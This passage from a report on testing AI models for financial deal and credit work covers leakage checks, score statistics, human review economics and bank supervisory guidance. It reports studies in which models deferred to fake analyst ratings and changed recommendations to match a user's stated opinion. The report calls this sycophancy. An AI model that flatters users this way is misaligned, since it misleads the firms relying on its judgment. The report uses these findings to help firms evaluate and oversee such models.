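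Suppose a model's recommendations match the reference answers on 70 of 100 older deals and 58 of 100 newer ones. The model's memory of the older deals could explain the 12-point drop, but the newer deals may also be harder, perhaps because interest rates changed or the test's author found fewer documents. The selection of cases can differ too. Paleka and colleagues point out that a company that shuts down soon disappears from the news, so an author who looks for past cases in news archives will miss many failures that a live test would include.

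The author can estimate the change in difficulty by giving both sets to analysts who don't recognize the deals, or to an older model whose training ended before any of the deals took place.

| | Older deals | Newer deals | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Analysts who don't recognize the deals | 64% | 57% | 7 points |

The analysts also did worse on the newer deals, which leaves only five points of the model's drop that memory might explain. With 100 deals in each group, the margin of error on those five points is about 19 if the scores are independent, so the difference is too small to establish a leak. If the analysts had instead done seven points better on the newer deals, the unexplained drop would be 19 points, about as large as the margin of error. Even equal scores on old and new deals wouldn't rule out leakage, because the older deals may have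 been harder and memory may have made up for it.

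## Deciding how far to rely on a model

A bank that has tested a model with a fair answer key and no leaks still has to decide what the model may do. A score of 70% can be enough to choose between two models but far too low to let either approve a loan.

### What a score can justify

Choosing between models takes the least evidence. Both need the same tasks, tools and grader, and the gap between them has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 tasks right and model B gets 62. A alone is right on 15 tasks, B alone is right on 7, and on the other 78 they are both right or both wrong. Then

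margin of error = 1.96 × √(15 + 7 − 8² ÷ 100) = 9.1 points

and A's lead of eight points could be luck. The order may also change with the work, as it did for Inkling Small, which came sixth on questions about credit agreements and last on whole deals. A buyer should therefore repeat the comparison on documents like its own.

Scores for separate parts of a test can show where a model is weak. AllMind's *Equity Research Automation Statistics* (2026), a vendor's page, reports that the best category scores on Finance Agent v2 were 79.1% for earnings analysis and 34.5% for financial modeling. A firm could reasonably start with earnings summaries. But a low category score doesn't show which step went wrong, because a bad financial model may come from a wrong input, a wrong method or broken formulas. The tester can find the faulty step by supplying the right answer to one step at a time, such as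 the correct EBITDA, and seeing how much the rest of the work improves.

A firm that has a person review a model's work needs evidence of how the two perform together. The model's score alone doesn't show how many of its mistakes a busy reviewer will catch, or whether checking the work takes longer than doing it.

Using a model's work without reviewing it requires the most evidence. The firm needs to know how often the model makes serious errors on the firm's own documents and what the worst ones would cost. Showing that serious errors are rare takes many cases, because a model that makes none in n independent cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Sixty deals without a serious error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 such deals.

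Exam results justify much less reliance on a model than they seem to. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on mock exams for all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. The best scores were 97.6% at Level I, 94.3% at Level II and 92.0% on the written answers at Level III, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models now ace all three CFA exam levels*. Another model graded the written answers and may have favored long ones.

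The CFA Institute, which sets the real exams, published a response by the analyst Michinori Kanokogi, *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?* (2026). Kanokogi argues that the curriculum contains what the profession has managed to write down, while judgment comes from experience. AI agents can still miss inconsistent assumptions, or management claims that an experienced analyst would question. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits how exams work. Candidates get the relevant facts and a set question, while a deal team has to work out which question matters.

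### Failures that a single request can miss

Most benchmarks use neutrally worded questions and score the model's first answer. In a real firm, the person asking often already has a view and may have spent months on the deal.

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested whether an opinion in the file changes a model's answer. Models read 8,868 analyst reports and rated each company as bullish, neutral or bearish. The reports came with the analyst's rating, no rating or a fake one, and the models tended to follow whatever rating they were given. Following a real rating can be sensible, because the analyst may know more than the report contains, but a fake rating carries no such knowledge. The experiment didn't test whether models also defer to the person asking, but the summary of Kanokogi's article calls AI "sycophantic", meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

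A firm can measure how much a user's opinion sways the model by giving it 40 deal files with three versions of the request. One is neutral, one adds "I think we should buy", and one adds "I think we should walk away", with no reasons given. If the model recommends buying in 24 cases after the neutral request, 31 after the favorable one and 17 after the unfavorable one, the user's opinion alone has changed the result in at least 14 of the 40 deals. A test with only neutral requests would not reveal this. The firm should also have a user object to correct answers, since Bui found that mistaken complaints can make agents abandon good work.

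**Favoring certain companies or strategies.** A model can also hold on too firmly to a view of its own. For *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) had one model invent reasons to buy and to sell 427 large US stocks, with each reason implying a 5% price move. Six models then read equal numbers of both and had to choose "buy" or "sell". They did this ten times per stock, with the reasons in random order. The researchers measured

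preference = |buys − sells| ÷ 10

so nine buys and one sell give 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 on the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 on the smallest quarter, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40.

Lee, Seo and colleagues interpret this as a preference for large companies, probably caused by the larger amount of training text about them. But the formula gives ten sells the same score as ten buys, so the scores are better evidence that DeepSeek-V3 gave firmer recommendations on large companies than that it favored them.

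The result for investment strategies is clearer. In another test, one side argued that a recent price trend would continue and the other that it would reverse. All six models leaned toward the reversal, four of them by a statistically significant margin.

A leaning that only breaks ties does little harm, but these leanings persisted even when the opposing evidence was stronger. Models nearly always switched sides when they were given only opposing arguments, but did so much less often when the file also contained a few supporting ones, even though the opposing arguments were always in the majority. When the opposing arguments implied a 15% price move and the supporting ones 5%, most models still switched less than 60% of the time.

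The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and the evidence was artificial. As Lee, Seo and colleagues point out, a reasoning model could just compare the percentages, so the test may not work on current models. A firm would have to write arguments that can't be settled by comparing numbers.

*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites other studies that found that models' choices depend on the order of the options and that their confidence varies with a company's size and sector. To look for such biases, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing the company's name and leaving the rest of the file alone. If the model then changes its recommendation, it is relying on something outside the file.

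**A model's confidence may not track its accuracy.** Lee, Seo and colleagues also examined the probabilities that two models gave to "buy" and "sell". GPT-4.1 was less confident when the evidence was evenly split than when most of it pointed one way. DeepSeek-V3 was more confident when the evidence was evenly split. A firm that sent only DeepSeek-V3's low-confidence answers to a person would have checked many of the clear cases and left the evenly split ones unchecked.

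Kong and colleagues blame overconfidence partly on training that rewards specific answers more than admissions of ignorance. They want tests to accept "do not know" as a valid answer. A tester can do this by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "do not know" and −c for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "do not know" only if the model's chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c), which is 80% if c is 4.

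Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 for their position paper. Only 26.8% mentioned lookahead bias, and 1.2% mentioned that leaving out failed companies inflates results. They propose a checklist under which a result that fails any item can't support a claim about real use. One item requires developers to disclose the latest date in their training data. Few commercial models could meet this requirement in a way that outsiders can verify, so a firm has good reason to test models on its most recent deals.

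### Analysts who work with AI

The best evidence on AI-assisted analysts comes from a change at FactSet, a financial data company. In December 2023, it added an AI assistant, Mercury, at no extra charge. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares how analysts' reports that cited FactSet changed afterward with how other reports changed, using 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

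The FactSet reports became richer, with 26% more sources, 24% broader coverage of topics and 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But the analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, had small teams, or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

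Xue and colleagues trained a random forest on the same reports, company accounts and earlier forecasts to test whether the information itself had become worse. The model's accuracy didn't fall, even in cases where busy analysts did worse. The most likely explanation is that the analysts received more conflicting signals than they had time to weigh.

This study wasn't a randomized experiment. A citation of FactSet doesn't prove that the analyst used Mercury, and the analysts who began citing it after the launch may have differed from the rest. The results held when the researchers classified whole brokers or analysts as exposed instead of single reports, which lessens that concern. Current tools are also much better than those of 2024. Even so, if a firm tests a model with analysts who have plenty of time and then doubles their workload because the model is fast, the firm may not get the accuracy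 it measured.

Surveys of AI in finance mostly measure speed. In Hebbia's *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, 71% of finance teams said AI had sped up due diligence, but 59% rechecked most or all of its output. Hebbia sells AI software for this work, and people can misjudge how much time they save. AllMind cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 55% of 131 asset managers had built AI into at least one investment process, but only 8% reported better returns.

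There seems to be no published trial that randomly assigns deal reviewers to work with or without a model and counts the important problems they miss. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered a trial with a useful design for a related question. Finance and human resources managers all review the same documents, which contain planted errors. The researchers tell some managers that the documents were written by an AI tool, others by an "AI employee", and others by a human employee.

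### When a second review pays for itself

Suppose a typical deal has four material issues, meaning problems large enough to change the price or the decision. A model misses each with a probability of 5%, and a miss costs the buyer $2 million on average. The expected loss is

4 × 5% × $2 million = $400,000 per deal.

A full second review by lawyers costs $300,000. It pays only if it catches more than $300,000 ÷ $400,000 = 75% of the model's misses. The answer depends heavily on the miss rate:

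| Model's miss rate | Expected loss per deal | Share of misses the review must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $160,000 | Can't break even |
| 3.75% | $300,000 | 100% |
| 5% | $400,000 | 75% |
| 10% | $800,000 | 38% |
| 20% | $1.6 million | 19% |

Most firms will not know their miss rate well enough to rely on a single row of the table. If a model missed 6 of 120 issues in a test, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 10%. Review can't pay for itself at a 2% miss rate, but at 10% it needs to catch only about four in ten misses to do so.

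The catch rate is also easy to overestimate. A lawyer who finds 90% of all material issues may find only 60% of those the model missed, because both overlook the same buried clauses. The review would then save $240,000 and cost $300,000. To measure the catch rate correctly, a firm has to give reviewers files in which the model has missed something.

A smaller review may be the better choice. Suppose a lawyer rereads only the ten largest contracts, for $60,000. The review is worth its cost if the lawyer catches more than 15% of the misses. Catching 40% saves $160,000, for a net gain of $100,000 per deal.

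Expected loss doesn't show how bad a single miss could be. A 2% chance of losing $20 million has an expected loss of $400,000, but a small fund might not survive the full loss. Such a fund could sensibly pay for a review that costs more than it saves on average, much as people buy insurance.

### What supervisors require and who is responsible

US bank supervisors' general guidance on models doesn't cover generative AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose controls for them under their own risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices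 or violations of law.

Its principles are still useful for language models. They include testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterward, and having it challenged by independent experts with enough standing to force changes. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* (2026) for its examiners. The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A basic program that can send payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only writes internal drafts.

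The OCC framework distinguishes human control in which a person approves each output before anyone uses it from control in which a person monitors the system and can step in, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

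The UK's rules on model risk are broader. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has set principles for banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it can cover a system that writes credit memos. The regulator also expects a named senior manager to be responsible for how the bank handles model risk.

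Under the EU's AI Act, systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. Valuing a company or reviewing a deal isn't on the high-risk list. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so a consumer lender should check which date now applies.

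The firm that uses a model generally remains responsible for a wrong recommendation. Under the OCC framework, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, and Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. Depending on its contracts, a firm may recover some losses from the vendor or an insurer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave large gaps. Before using the model, a firm should decide who signs each recommendation and give that person enough time to disagree with the model's output.

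### A test on the firm's own deals

A firm can get most of the missing evidence from deals it has already closed or turned down.

1. Take every deal from a fixed period, including rejected ones, and keep only documents from before each decision. Deals that closed after the model's release are best.

2. Have at least three people who didn't work on a deal list its material issues independently, without knowing how it turned out. An issue is settled if they all accept it after comparing evidence, and disputed if they still disagree. Extra models can't replace these reviewers. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave AI models the research task that 164 human teams had done, and the spread of results was different.

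3. Compare an analyst alone, the model alone and an analyst with the model. Use different analysts for each version of a deal, assign them at random, and give them their normal workload. Record the hours as well as the misses.

4. Repeat part of the test with a user who states an opinion, and with company names swapped.

5. Report settled and disputed issues separately.

Suppose the firm tests 30 deals with 120 settled issues and 40 disputed ones:

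| | Analyst alone | Model alone | Analyst with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled issues missed | 12 (10%) | 6 (5%) | 4 (3%) |
| Disputed issues presented as disputed | 22 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Hours of human work per deal | 60 | 0 | 35 |

The model misses fewer settled issues than the analyst, though the gap could be due to chance. But it gives only one side of most disputed issues, as if nobody disagreed. On these numbers, the firm could let the model draft the issues list, but it would still need an analyst to check the draft and make all the disputed calls.

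The firm should also decide in advance when the model must refer a question to a person. It could require a referral when:

- documents conflict and the choice between them would change the price by more than 2%
- an issue could cost more than $5 million
- repeated runs give different recommendations, or the answer changes with the user's opinion
- the question is on the firm's list of disputed issues
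- a document that the decision depends on is missing.

These rules can't catch an issue the model missed. A person therefore also has to read some documents, such as the largest contracts and a random sample of the rest, whatever the model reports. If that reading finds more misses than the test predicted, the firm should go back to full review until it knows why. It should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or the firm enters a new kind of deal.
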